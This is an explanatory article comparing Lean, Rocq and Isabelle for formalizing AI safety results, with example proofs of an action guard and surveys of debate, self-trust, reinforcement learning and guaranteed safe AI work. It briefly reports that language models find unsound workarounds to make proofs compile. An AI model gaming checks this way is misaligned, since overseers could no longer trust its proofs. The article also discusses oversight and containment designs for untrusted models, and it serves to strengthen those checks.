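# Choosing between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle for AI safety formalization

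## What are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and what do they check?

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which people, and increasingly AI models, write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Mathematicians use them to confirm theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate for referees to check by reading. Engineers use them to prove that a compiler or an operating system behaves as its design requires. AI safety involves both kinds of work, since some of its arguments are mathematical, such as those about when an agent has a reason to resist correction, and some of its protections are software that must withstand a capable adversary. A project normally has to commit to one proof assistant, because a proof written for one does not run in another.

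*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) uses "formal proof" to mean a proof checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that computers do the checking. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people roughly 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

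Rocq is the oldest of the three. According to its own history, Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet started it in 1984 at the French research institute INRIA, and Christine Paulin extended its logic in 1991. It was called Coq until 2025. Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle at Cambridge in the 1980s, and much of its later development happened in Munich. Isabelle supports several logics, but *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) calls higher-order logic by far the most important. Below, "Isabelle" means the version that uses this logic, Isabelle/HOL. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and persuaded the company to make it open source.

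### The parts of a proof assistant

A user first writes definitions (what an action is, what a guard does) and then a statement to prove about them. The statement and the definitions it relies on form the specification.

The user then writes the proof, usually with tactics, which are commands that each build part of it automatically, rather than by spelling out every logical step. Lean's tutorial compares tactics to the instructions a mathematician gives a reader, such as to expand a definition, use a lemma or simplify. Tactics can be large and buggy programs, but users don't have to trust them because a small component called the kernel checks whether the finished proof is valid. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* points out that it cannot get an incorrect one accepted.

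The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) compare this arrangement to a certificate in cryptography. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, and an AI model can do it, as long as a small checker tests the resulting proof.

New proofs can cite a library, which is a collection of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count.

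### One guard, three proofs

Suppose an AI system proposes actions, and a guard checks each one before it takes effect. The guard passes an action if it is on the allowed list and otherwise substitutes a fallback, such as doing nothing. The theorem to prove is that if the fallback is allowed, then every action the guard outputs is allowed. The code calls the guard `shield` because Lean already uses the name `guard` for something else.

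In Lean:

```lean
def shield {A : Type} (allowed : A → Bool) (fallback a : A) : A :=
  if allowed a then a else fallback

theorem shield_ok {A : Type} (allowed : A → Bool) (fallback a : A)
    (h : allowed fallback = true) :
    allowed (shield allowed fallback a) = true := by
  unfold shield
  split
  · assumption
  · exact h
```

The first line names the function and its inputs. `A` is any type of action, and the curly braces mean that Lean works out which one from context. `allowed` tests an action and returns true or false. `fallback` and `a` are actions, and the `A` after the last colon means the result is an action too. The second line is the guard itself.

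The theorem takes the same inputs as `shield`, plus an assumption, `h`, that the fallback passes the test. Its conclusion, written after the colon, is that the guard's output passes the test. The word `by` starts a list of tactics. `unfold shield` replaces the name with its definition, so the goal now contains the if-expression. `split` turns that goal into two, one for each branch. In the first branch, the goal is to prove that `allowed a` is true. Lean has already recorded this as a hypothesis, so `assumption` finds it and proves the goal. In the second branch, the output is the fallback, so `exact h` proves the goal.

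In Rocq:

```coq
Definition shield {A : Type} (allowed : A -> bool) (fallback a : A) : A :=
  if allowed a then a else fallback.
```

Theorem shield_ok : forall (A : Type) (allowed : A -> bool) (fallback a : A),
  allowed fallback = true -> allowed (shield allowed fallback a) = true.
Proof.
  intros A allowed fallback a h.
  unfold shield.
  destruct (allowed a) eqn:E.
  - exact E.
  - exact h.
Qed.
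```

The definition matches Lean's almost symbol for symbol. In the theorem, `forall` introduces the variables, and the arrow between the two equations means "implies". `Proof` begins the tactics. `intros` names the variables and calls the assumption `h`, and `unfold` works as it did in Lean. `destruct` splits the proof into two cases, one for each value the test can return, and records that value in an equation, `E`. In the first case, `E` is exactly the goal. In the second, the goal is about the fallback, and `h` proves it. `Qed` sends the finished proof to the kernel.

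In Isabelle:

```isabelle
definition shield :: "('a ⇒ bool) ⇒ 'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ 'a" where
  "shield allowed fallback a = (if allowed a then a else fallback)"

lemma shield_ok:
  assumes "allowed fallback"
  shows "allowed (shield allowed fallback a)"
  using assms by (simp add: shield_def)
```

`'a` stands for any type of action, and the arrows in the first line mean that `shield` takes a test and two actions and returns an action. The second line defines `shield`. `lemma` names the theorem, `assumes` gives the hypothesis and `shows` gives the conclusion. The hypothesis and conclusion don't need "= true" because formulas in Isabelle/HOL are themselves terms of type `bool`, as Isabelle's *Programming and Proving* explains.

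The last line is the whole proof. `using assms` passes the hypothesis to `simp`, a tactic that rewrites a goal with known equations. `simp` unfolds a definition only if the user adds it, which is why the proof needs `add: shield_def`, but it splits an if-expression into its two cases automatically. Isabelle's *Theory Types_and_funs*, a tutorial chapter, describes both behaviours. The shorter proof is weak evidence about automation, because a Lean user could also finish both cases at once with `split <;> assumption`.

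Once the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, but it may not be useful. A guard that ignored every proposal and always returned the fallback would also satisfy this specification. A careful author would add a second theorem stating that the guard returns `a` unchanged when `allowed a` is true. Neither theorem shows whether `allowed` excludes exactly the actions a person would want to forbid, or whether a series of individually allowed actions could add up to harm.

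Freer and Subramanian call this gap specification risk and give an example from calculus. Mathlib contains a theorem giving the derivative of x^p as p·x^(p−1) with no conditions on x or p. The theorem holds because Mathlib defines the derivative to be 0 wherever none exists, so a reader who takes it for the textbook rule may draw a wrong conclusion. They advise reviewing definitions separately from proofs, and having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it.

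Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, ranks wrong definitions as the most important worry that remains after a proof has been fully checked, and considers them a bigger worry for real-world problems than for mathematics. He complains that computer security researchers have often formalized models and protocols in ways that favour the result they wanted. AI safety seems at least as exposed to this problem, because few of its central terms have an agreed mathematical definition.

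### Dependent types and higher-order logic

The three guards look alike because the example uses only simple types. A type specifies what kind of thing an expression is, such as a number, an action or a list of actions. In Lean and Rocq, a type can also depend on a value. "List of actions" is an ordinary type, whereas "list of actions of length n" is a dependent type. Dependent types let Lean and Rocq catch some mistakes as type errors before any proof begins, such as a program that tries to read the first element of an empty list or item 7 of a list of 5. Isabelle's higher-order logic has no dependent types. Paulson and colleagues describe it as a typed logic with functions and Booleans, and therefore also sets.

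IRIF's *Advanced dependent types*, material from a 2023 Rocq course in Paris, shows a drawback of dependent types with a program that reverses a list. If the list has first element x and a remainder of length n, the program reverses the remainder and then attaches x at the end. The result has length n + 1, but the function's type requires length 1 + n. Although these are equal, Rocq rejects the program and reports that it found a list of length `n0 + 1` where it expected one of length `S n0` (`S` means "one more than").

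The reason lies in how Rocq computes sums. Its library defines addition by two equations that examine the first number:

```
0 + m    =  m
S p + m  =  S (p + m)
```

In 1 + n, the first number is known, so the equations apply and the sum computes to `S n`. In n + 1, the first number is the unknown n, so neither equation applies and the computation gets stuck. A short proof by induction shows that the two sums are always equal, but Rocq compares types only by computing, without looking for proofs. Equality that computation alone can confirm is called definitional equality, and equality that needs a proof is called propositional equality. Rocq does treat the list lengths 1 + 4 and 3 + 2 as equal, since both compute to 5.

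The fix is a cast, a function that takes the list and a proof that n + 1 = 1 + n and returns the same list under the other type. The reversed list still will not evaluate, because Rocq's standard library hides the proof of that equation from evaluation, so the students have to prove it again in a form that evaluation can use. The course calls the experience a "definitional nightmare".

Lean has the same problem the other way round. Its addition examines the second number, so n + 1 computes and 1 + n gets stuck. Lean's programming textbook explains that, as a result, once a function appears inside a type, other code depends on how that function is written, and replacing it with an equivalent but faster version can break programs elsewhere.

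This problem does not arise in Isabelle. A list has the type `list`, and its length is a separate fact, such as `length xs = n + 1`, which tactics can rewrite like any other equation. However, an empty list has the same type as a non-empty one, so any condition that Lean could put in the type must be an assumption in each theorem that needs it.

People disagree about which trade-off is better, and the most quotable opinions come from interested parties. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims an "overwhelming consensus" among mathematicians that dependent types suit formal mathematics better, and gives the example of the tangent space, a vector space that varies from point to point on a curved surface. Paulson, in *Why not just use Lean?*, answers that Mathlib itself discourages dependent types, and that he and his colleagues found they could formalize advanced mathematics in Isabelle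 once they stopped trying to make everything a type. He admits that as late as 2017 he would have been more cautious about what Isabelle could formalize. Much safety work, including the guard, concerns finite sets of actions, probabilities and numerical bounds, and for this work the difference is probably one of convenience. The difference should matter more for a project whose objects vary with a parameter, such as networks with layers of different widths.

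### Classical and constructive proof

A classical mathematician assumes that every statement is either true or false, and accepts a proof that something exists even if the proof gives no way to find it. Constructive mathematics does not make that assumption. A constructive proof of "A or B" must show which one holds, and a constructive proof that something exists must supply the object. The benefit is that such a proof contains a method of computation.

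Rocq comes from the constructive tradition, though by its own account its logic also accommodates classical axioms for users who want them. Rocq can extract runnable programs from finished developments, and users of CompCert, a verified C compiler, run a program extracted this way.

Lean's underlying logic is similar to Rocq's, and the classical axiom of choice is optional in both. Mathlib and Lean's tactics use it freely, though, and the project does not aim to support constructive mathematics. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, usually some or all of three standard ones: choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one. Isabelle/HOL is classical throughout, and its users seldom discuss the issue.

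Paulson blames what he calls an obsession with constructive proofs for keeping mathematicians away from Rocq, so that they took up Lean instead. He may be biased because he built Isabelle, a rival system, but Lean's rise among mathematicians fits his account.

This distinction can matter to a safety project. In Rocq, without added axioms, the guard's `allowed` has to be a program that returns an answer. In Isabelle, it can be any property, including "this action never leads to a catastrophe", which no program can decide in general. The Isabelle theorem holds even for such a property, so proving it doesn't show that anyone can build the guard.

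### Two designs for trusting the kernel

Everything above rests on the kernel, and the three systems protect it in two different ways.

Lean and Rocq keep a proof term, a complete record of the proof in the language of the logic. Both treat a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof the same way it checks a program for type errors. In Rocq, typing `Print shield_ok` displays the term that the tactics built. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can export the term and check it with a different program. Paulson calls this the de Bruijn criterion, after N.G. de Bruijn, whose AUTOMATH system dates from 1968. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++ and mention a separate checker, Nanoda, which other programmers wrote in Rust.

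Isabelle uses a 1970s design named after the first system to use it, LCF. Robin Milner had kept running out of memory with an earlier version at Stanford, on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, so at Edinburgh he decided to store theorems but discard their proofs. Because a bug might then create a theorem that nobody had proved, he made "theorem" a protected data type. The only functions that can produce a value of that type are the rules of inference inside the kernel, and the programming language, ML, rejects any code that tries to produce one another way. A tactic can use any method to plan a proof, but it must call those functions to produce a theorem.

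The LCF design saves a great deal of memory, but a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran the proof. By default, Isabelle produces no certificate that a second program could check. Lean's developers argue that independent rechecking matters more now that AI models produce very large proofs. Paulson thinks it wasteful to store tens of megabytes of proof terms when the logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Lean's developers reply that shared storage and loading terms only on demand keep the overhead lower than people assume. Paulson's objection is reasonable for someone checking their own work, but it is weaker when the proof comes from a source the recipient has no reason to trust, which is common in AI safety.

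The kernels also differ in how they handle recursion. No logical definition may recurse forever, because a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1 would give 0 = 1 after subtracting f(n) from both sides. Rocq's kernel checks for this. Lean translates recursion into simpler building blocks before the definition reaches the kernel, so the code that handles recursion doesn't have to be trusted. Neither design rules out a soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a false statement.

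### Three kinds of safety work

Safety projects bring three kinds of work to these systems, and each depends on different strengths.

Some AI safety formalization consists of proving theorems about agents, learning and oversight. A researcher might prove that an agent allows its operators to switch it off under certain conditions, or bound how often a learning algorithm will err on new data. Such proofs need a broad library of probability, analysis and algebra. The hardest part is often choosing formal definitions of "agent" or "oversight" that match what people mean by those words.

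Other projects verify the software and hardware around AI systems, such as the operating system that isolates a model, the compiler that builds it, and the rules that determine which files and accounts the model can reach. The guard is a toy example of this kind. Freer and Subramanian prove a similar property in Lean, that a single "deny" anywhere in a list of policy decisions makes the final answer "deny". Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules, has a Lean model with the same structure, and work on that model revealed four bugs that testing had missed. The seL4 project proved the full functional correctness of an operating system kernel in Isabelle. The choice of prover for such a project depends on how much verified software it can build on and how firmly its proofs connect to the code that runs.

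An AI model can also supply a proof with its output, showing that a theorem holds or that a program meets its specification. The recipient then runs the checker instead of trusting the model. Hales records that a Lean formalization accompanied OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The recipient still has to read the statement being proved and judge whether it is the right one. The checker also has to catch unsound workarounds. Freer and Subramanian warn that a language model will find ways to make its code compile, including unsound ones, even if it has no intention to deceive.

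## What have AI safety researchers formalized, and in which systems?

Most published formalizations with a stated link to AI safety are of theorems about oversight, self-modifying agents or learning algorithms. Researchers have used Lean, Rocq and Isabelle for this work, but two of the earliest projects used other proof assistants.

### A debate protocol in Lean

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), all then at Google DeepMind, used Lean to check the main theorem of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long for a person to check. Two models argue over an answer, and a person judges only the point on which they disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, but their theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper gives protocols in which the honest debater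 needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with no limits.

The theorem concerns a task of T steps, some of which depend on human judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step is to discard studies with clear flaws. Since people disagree about flaws, the theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each yes-or-no question at random with a fixed probability of "yes". The Lean code calls the debaters Alice and Bob and the verifier Vera. Alice claims that the task's final answer is yes, and Bob disputes it. They go through the task one step at a time:

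1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as "yes". She might put the chance that a rater finds a clear flaw in a certain study at 3/4.
2. If Bob accepts her figure, a random draw with that probability settles the step and they move on.
3. If Bob objects, the debate stops. Vera puts the question to human raters many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close, and Bob wins otherwise.

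If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict. People therefore judge at most one step, however long the task is.

The debate is vulnerable to small errors that add up. If Alice misstates every probability by about 1/T, Vera may not notice any single error, yet the final probability can change substantially. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the task is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than K·δ. Under that assumption, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever the opponent does, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human answers grows with K² and does not depend on T.

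Every task of T steps satisfies the assumption for some K proportional to T, but debate saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the published constants, Vera collects about 20 million answers to settle one objection even when K = 1. The theorem describes growth rates, so this figure doesn't predict what a practical system would need, but it shows that "a constant number of queries" can be very large. No proof assistant can determine whether real tasks have a small K.

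Formalizing the theorem changed it in several places. The constants in the Lean version differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean ones when in doubt. The Lean theorem is also slightly stronger, because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for all inputs at once.

The Lean proof is also narrower than the paper's. According to the project's README, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it ignores memory use and counts only oracle queries as time, so the paper's bounds on total running time still depend on the informal proof. In the paper, Alice and Bob generate each random draw together so that neither can rig it, but the Lean version takes the randomness from outside. Anyone building the protocol would have to secure that step separately.

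Formalizing in Lean also required decisions about how to represent probability. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) explains that he wrote his own type for distributions with finitely many outcomes because Mathlib's more general type kept requiring proofs that averages exist. He defined computations so that they can query an oracle but never inspect it, which makes it possible to count each player's queries. The Lean statement has a soundness of 3/5 because it uses the honest debater's chance of winning, whereas the paper he formalized has 2/5 because it uses the dishonest debater's. The two conditions are the same, but a reader comparing the numbers could easily think they differ.

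The proof assumes that debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that human answers are reliable enough on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list relaxing both assumptions as open problems. Another open problem is that a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The same three authors took up this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. The Lean proof covers only the 2023 protocol.

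### Agents that reason about their successors

An AI system that can rewrite itself should first check that its successor will be safe. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the action is safe. To rely on this, the original system must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes that difficult, because a consistent formal system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" can already prove φ. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

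Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on this problem for years, mostly on paper. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a partial solution in HOL4, a relative of Isabelle that uses much the same logic. They placed a copy of higher-order logic inside HOL4 and assumed in the outer logic that a very large infinite set, called a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists. They used that set to build a model where everything provable in the inner logic is true. Their program then proves that a given statement means the same thing in the model as outside it. Together these facts give the outer logic the required principle, that any statement proved in the inner logic is true.

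The inner logic can't use the same assumption, so one such step does not help a system that will replace itself many times. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install any update that comes with a proof of safety. They write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and the versions it permits, stay safe through t updates". Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, a tower of t cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Trusting that proof requires a tower of t + 1. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to guarantee, so the same argument works at the next stage.

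MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains why researchers did this by machine. Fallenstein thought that if they studied only the theory, they might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. They did run into an unexpected difficulty with definitions that apply to many types at once. The model has to interpret each use of such a definition separately and keep objects of different types apart.

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, then tried to build an agent on this foundation. As with the guard in the previous section, an untrusted program suggests a command, along with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A small verifier checks the proof and outputs the default if the check fails. The agent lives in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can inspect and reprogram one another. Every proof had to include a formal copy of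 Botworld, and their tools slowed down disproportionately as definitions accumulated. They had only partly proved the design correct, and Kumar estimated that a full self-improving agent would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the tools it would rely on. They also considered most proofs about AI premature, because nobody had clear specifications.

In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) formalized the theorem in Agda, a proof assistant with dependent types. In the shortest version, they add the theorem as a rule to a tiny language and show that the rule causes no contradiction. In a longer one, they derive the theorem from the assumption that sentences can refer to themselves. They also apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though mutual cooperation is better for both than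 mutual betrayal. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other.

Dependent types let the authors define a type that contains only well-formed programs. In the longer version, the definitions of types and programs refer to each other in a way that Agda accepts directly, whereas Lean and Rocq would need a workaround.

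### Learning and decision theory

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, is the only subject close to AI safety that people have formalized at some length in Rocq, Isabelle and Lean.

Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, worked in Rocq, mostly at IBM Research. Earlier researchers had proved safety constraints for learning agents, including guards of the kind shown above, but had left the learning algorithm itself in the trusted computing base. CertRL starts to close this gap with value iteration, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each state leads to. It repeats one update:

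```
V_new(s) = max over a of  Σ over s′ of  T(s, a, s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′))
```

`T` is the probability that action `a` leads from state `s` to state `s′`, `R` is the reward, and `γ`, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Each update multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most `γ`. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that the estimates converge to a single answer, which the authors prove is the best achievable value. They took Banach's theorem from an existing Rocq development, and one of their central proofs is about as long in Rocq as in English. Like Irving, they used only distributions with finitely many outcomes.

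Value iteration requires knowing the probabilities in advance. An agent that learns from experience has only noisy samples, which makes the proofs much harder. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022) proved Dvoretzky's theorem, a general convergence result for such cases, and had to build a large probability library in Rocq to do so. They also dropped a technical condition from Dvoretzky's later version of the theorem after finding that his proof never used it.

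Chevallier proved the same theorem in Isabelle in 2024 and thought a proof for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, was very close. Zhang disagrees in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025). In its usual form, Q-learning converges only if the agent keeps returning to every combination of state and action, often enough that its adjustments there add up to infinity. Proving this requires a probability space of entire histories, which Chevallier had not built. Zhang has an interest in the gap being large because his own paper fills it, but the missing step is specific enough for others to check.

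Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed way of acting, converge. Mathlib already contained the theorem that constructs the space of histories, but it lacked good support for the differential-equation methods that most published proofs use, so he used the Robbins–Siegmund theorem instead. He thinks the field needs machine checking, and cites a peer-reviewed paper whose authors later conceded that a major result was entirely wrong. His paper also gives another example of specification risk. Mathlib's `IsMarkovKernel` means only that certain numbers are probabilities, and is unrelated to the Markov property that the next state depends only on the current one.

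Other Isabelle work is relevant to AI safety but isn't presented as safety research. Zhang cites Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's proofs for algorithms that solve decision problems with known probabilities, and Vajjha and colleagues describe Johannes Hölzl's library of Markov processes. The Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection of checked proofs, includes Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk's work on expected utility and Tobias Nipkow's work on Arrow's theorem about voting.

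Lean work on machine learning goes back at least to CertiGrad, a 2017 project that proved that a method for estimating gradients is correct on average. More recently, the FoML project formalized bounds on how well a trained model will do on new data, and Optlib covers optimization methods such as gradient descent. Lean work on decision theory seems sparser. *lunatic at large's shortform*, an undated forum post, reports that Mathlib contains almost no game theory.

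*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. The paper overstates this result by presenting it as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The theorem applies equally to an agent that wants something terrible, and it does not establish that any AI system satisfies the axioms. One comment in the paper's code reads "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but Lean does not check comments.

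### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for formal methods in AI safety is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out in 2024. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or other auditable evidence, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guard is a small example with almost no world model.

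If the world model were false, the proof would still be valid but would not make the system safe. The plan is also closer to containment than to alignment in the narrow sense, because it checks what a system does without necessarily changing what the system is trying to do.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-known funded attempt at formalization. It is building its own language and tools for world models, specifications and proof certificates rather than settling on Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. ARIA also planned an eight-figure grant for a new organization to train AI to specialize in these tools. It cancelled the grant in 2025 because it expected general-purpose models to learn to use them anyway, and decided to expand the tools instead.

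Related projects outside the programme use different systems. One prototype requires a language model to send a safety proof with each piece of code it suggests, and the user's computer checks the proof. The prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. Two 2025 benchmarks, Verina and CLEVER, use Lean to test whether AI can write programs together with specifications and proofs.

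Venture capitalists have invested in companies that combine AI with formal proof, especially in Lean. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI warn that this money will not improve AI security by default. Most of these companies began with mathematics and may move on to ordinary software quality, so somebody has to direct their tools at security problems such as containing an untrusted model.

### Why these systems?

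Few of these projects explain their choice of proof assistant, though most contain some clue to it.

| Project | System | Reported size or effort | Link to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Lean | Seven main files | Mainly an exercise in learning Lean 4 |
| Trust in successors, Fallenstein and Kumar | HOL4 | About 1,800 lines of ML and 1,000 of proof script | Extended Kumar's earlier work in HOL4 |
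| Löb's theorem, Gross and colleagues | Agda | 12 lines for the shortest version, about 100 for a longer one | Relied on dependent types |
| CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues | Rocq | 15 lines for one central proof | Reused Rocq libraries for analysis |
| Q-learning, Zhang | Lean | Three months part-time, with AI help and no earlier knowledge of Lean | Used Mathlib's probability theory |

None of these authors appears to have compared Lean, Rocq and Isabelle before starting. Kumar already had a formal model of higher-order logic in HOL4, and the IBM group kept adding to its own Rocq library. The debate proof is especially weak evidence for Lean, even though it comes from a leading AI company, because its authors wanted practice and wrote their own probability type. Recent projects mostly use Lean, but there are too few to tell whether that reflects its merits or its popularity. Counting projects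 would also understate the relevant work in Isabelle, because its users tend to file such results under economics or probability.

The evidence is better on how a system affects the work once someone has chosen it. Zhang chose which proof of convergence to formalize based on what Mathlib contained, and the Rocq group had to write a probability library before it could prove its theorem. Someone planning a similar proof would learn more from checking which of the theorems they need are already in each library than from asking which system other safety researchers use.

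## What does Lean's Mathlib let a safety researcher reuse?

Lean users looking for existing theorems mostly search Mathlib, a library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By October 2026, according to Hales, it had nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. The Lean community's *2021* review counted 72,847 theorems and 209 contributors, so the number of theorems has roughly quadrupled in under five years. About a third of the lines are comments or blank, judging by a count in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes the coverage as most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

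### How the library fits together

Mathlib is one coordinated library, not a collection of separate projects. Its contributors try to agree on one general definition of each concept, and anyone who changes a definition must repair everything in the library that relies on it. As a result, theorems about probability and geometry use the same definition of the real numbers, so a user can combine them without translation.

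Much of the reuse depends on type classes, which are named lists of operations and laws. For example, `CommMonoid` describes any type with a way of combining two elements, where order and grouping don't matter and one element leaves any other unchanged. Once someone has registered a proof that a type obeys these laws, every general lemma about commutative monoids applies to it, and Lean finds that proof automatically. A safety researcher might combine two access policies by allowing only what both allow. Order and grouping don't matter here, and combining any policy with the one that allows everything leaves it unchanged, so the researcher can register policies as a `CommMonoid` and use those lemmas.

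Lean has to search for these connections, and the search slows down as the network of classes grows. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign that split combined classes, such as "ordered commutative monoid", into separate ones for the algebra and the ordering. The redesign cut search time by 20% and changed how users must write their assumptions.

A person must approve every addition to Mathlib. Since the kernel already checks the proofs, reviewers concentrate on whether a definition is convenient and fits the rest of the library. About 30 maintainers make the final decisions, and most also teach, supervise or do administrative work. In August 2025 about 1,500 proposed changes were open. A safety project should therefore expect to keep most of its work in its own repository, as many large formalization projects do, and offer Mathlib only the parts that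 other people would use.

### From expected violations to a probability

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule. The expected number of violations is then at most 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. This holds even if the actions influence one another, because adding expected values doesn't require independence.

The operator may care more about the probability of at least one violation. Markov's inequality provides a bound. For a random quantity X that is never negative, and any ε > 0,

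```
P(X ≥ ε)  ≤  E(X) / ε
```

where E(X) is the expected value of X. If X is the number of violations and ε = 1, the probability of at least one violation is at most 0.01. The true probability may be much lower. If one run in 10,000 contains 100 violations and the others contain none, the expected number is still 0.01, but the probability of any violation is only 0.0001.

In Lean, with a general bound `b` in place of 0.01:

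```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory
open scoped ENNReal

theorem any_violation {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    (P : Measure Ω) [IsProbabilityMeasure P]
    (X : Ω → ℝ≥0∞) (hX : Measurable X) (b : ℝ≥0∞)
    (h : ∫⁻ ω, X ω ∂P ≤ b) :
    P {ω | 1 ≤ X ω} ≤ b := by
  have m := mul_meas_ge_le_lintegral (μ := P) hX 1
  rw [one_mul] at m
  exact m.trans h
```

`Ω` is the set of possible runs. `MeasurableSpace` specifies which sets of runs have a probability, and `P` assigns the probabilities. `X` gives the number of violations in each run, as a value in `ℝ≥0∞`, the non-negative real numbers together with infinity. `hX` is a technical condition from the definition of a random variable. `∫⁻` is the Lebesgue integral, which here is the expected value, so `h` means that the expected number of violations is at most `b`.

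The first line of the proof cites Markov's inequality from the library with ε = 1, which gives 1 · P(X ≥ 1) ≤ E(X). The second line removes the multiplication by 1, and the third combines the result with `h`. Mathlib's *Markov's inequality* page states the lemma for any measure, such as length or volume, so the proof never uses the fact that `P` is a probability.

The mathematical argument is short. The function that equals 1 on runs with at least one violation and 0 on all others never exceeds X, so its average, P(X ≥ 1), can't exceed the average of X. Without Mathlib, however, the researcher would first have to define measures and integrals over a possibly infinite set of runs and prove that a larger function has a larger integral.

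Irving avoided Mathlib's probability type because he would have had to prove that averages exist. Those proofs aren't necessary here, because an integral with values in `ℝ≥0∞` always exists, though it may be infinite. The Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* recommends stating theorems for general measures, even for finite problems like his, because they then work better with the rest of the library.

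According to the same guide, Mathlib has two integrals. The usual notation for expected value, `P[X]`, refers to the Bochner integral, which works for real-valued quantities. Mathlib sets this integral to 0 when `X` has no finite average. If `X` were real-valued with an infinite average, the assumption `P[X] ≤ 0.01` would therefore be true in Lean without bounding the actual average. A version of the theorem for real numbers needs an extra assumption that the average is finite.

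### Which fields does Mathlib cover?

| Field | In Mathlib | In separate Lean libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Broad coverage | Additions to Mathlib in progress |
| Random processes | Good in discrete time, partial in continuous time | Brownian motion |
| Game theory | None as of May 2026 | Equilibria, repeated games, auctions |
| Provability logic | None | Gödel's and Solovay's theorems |
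| Computability | Main classical theorems, with gaps | Complexity classes such as P and NP |

Probability is the strongest of these fields, though much of it is recent. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying, 2022) describes its formalization as one of the library's first developments in probability. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Ying also formalized conditional expectation, which many later proofs need.

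Mathlib also has kernels, functions that assign a probability distribution to each input. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes them as representing the effect of a random transformation. An environment that turns a state and an action into a distribution over next states is a kernel, and so is an agent that chooses its actions at random. A safety researcher can therefore use kernels to model their interaction without developing new probability theory.

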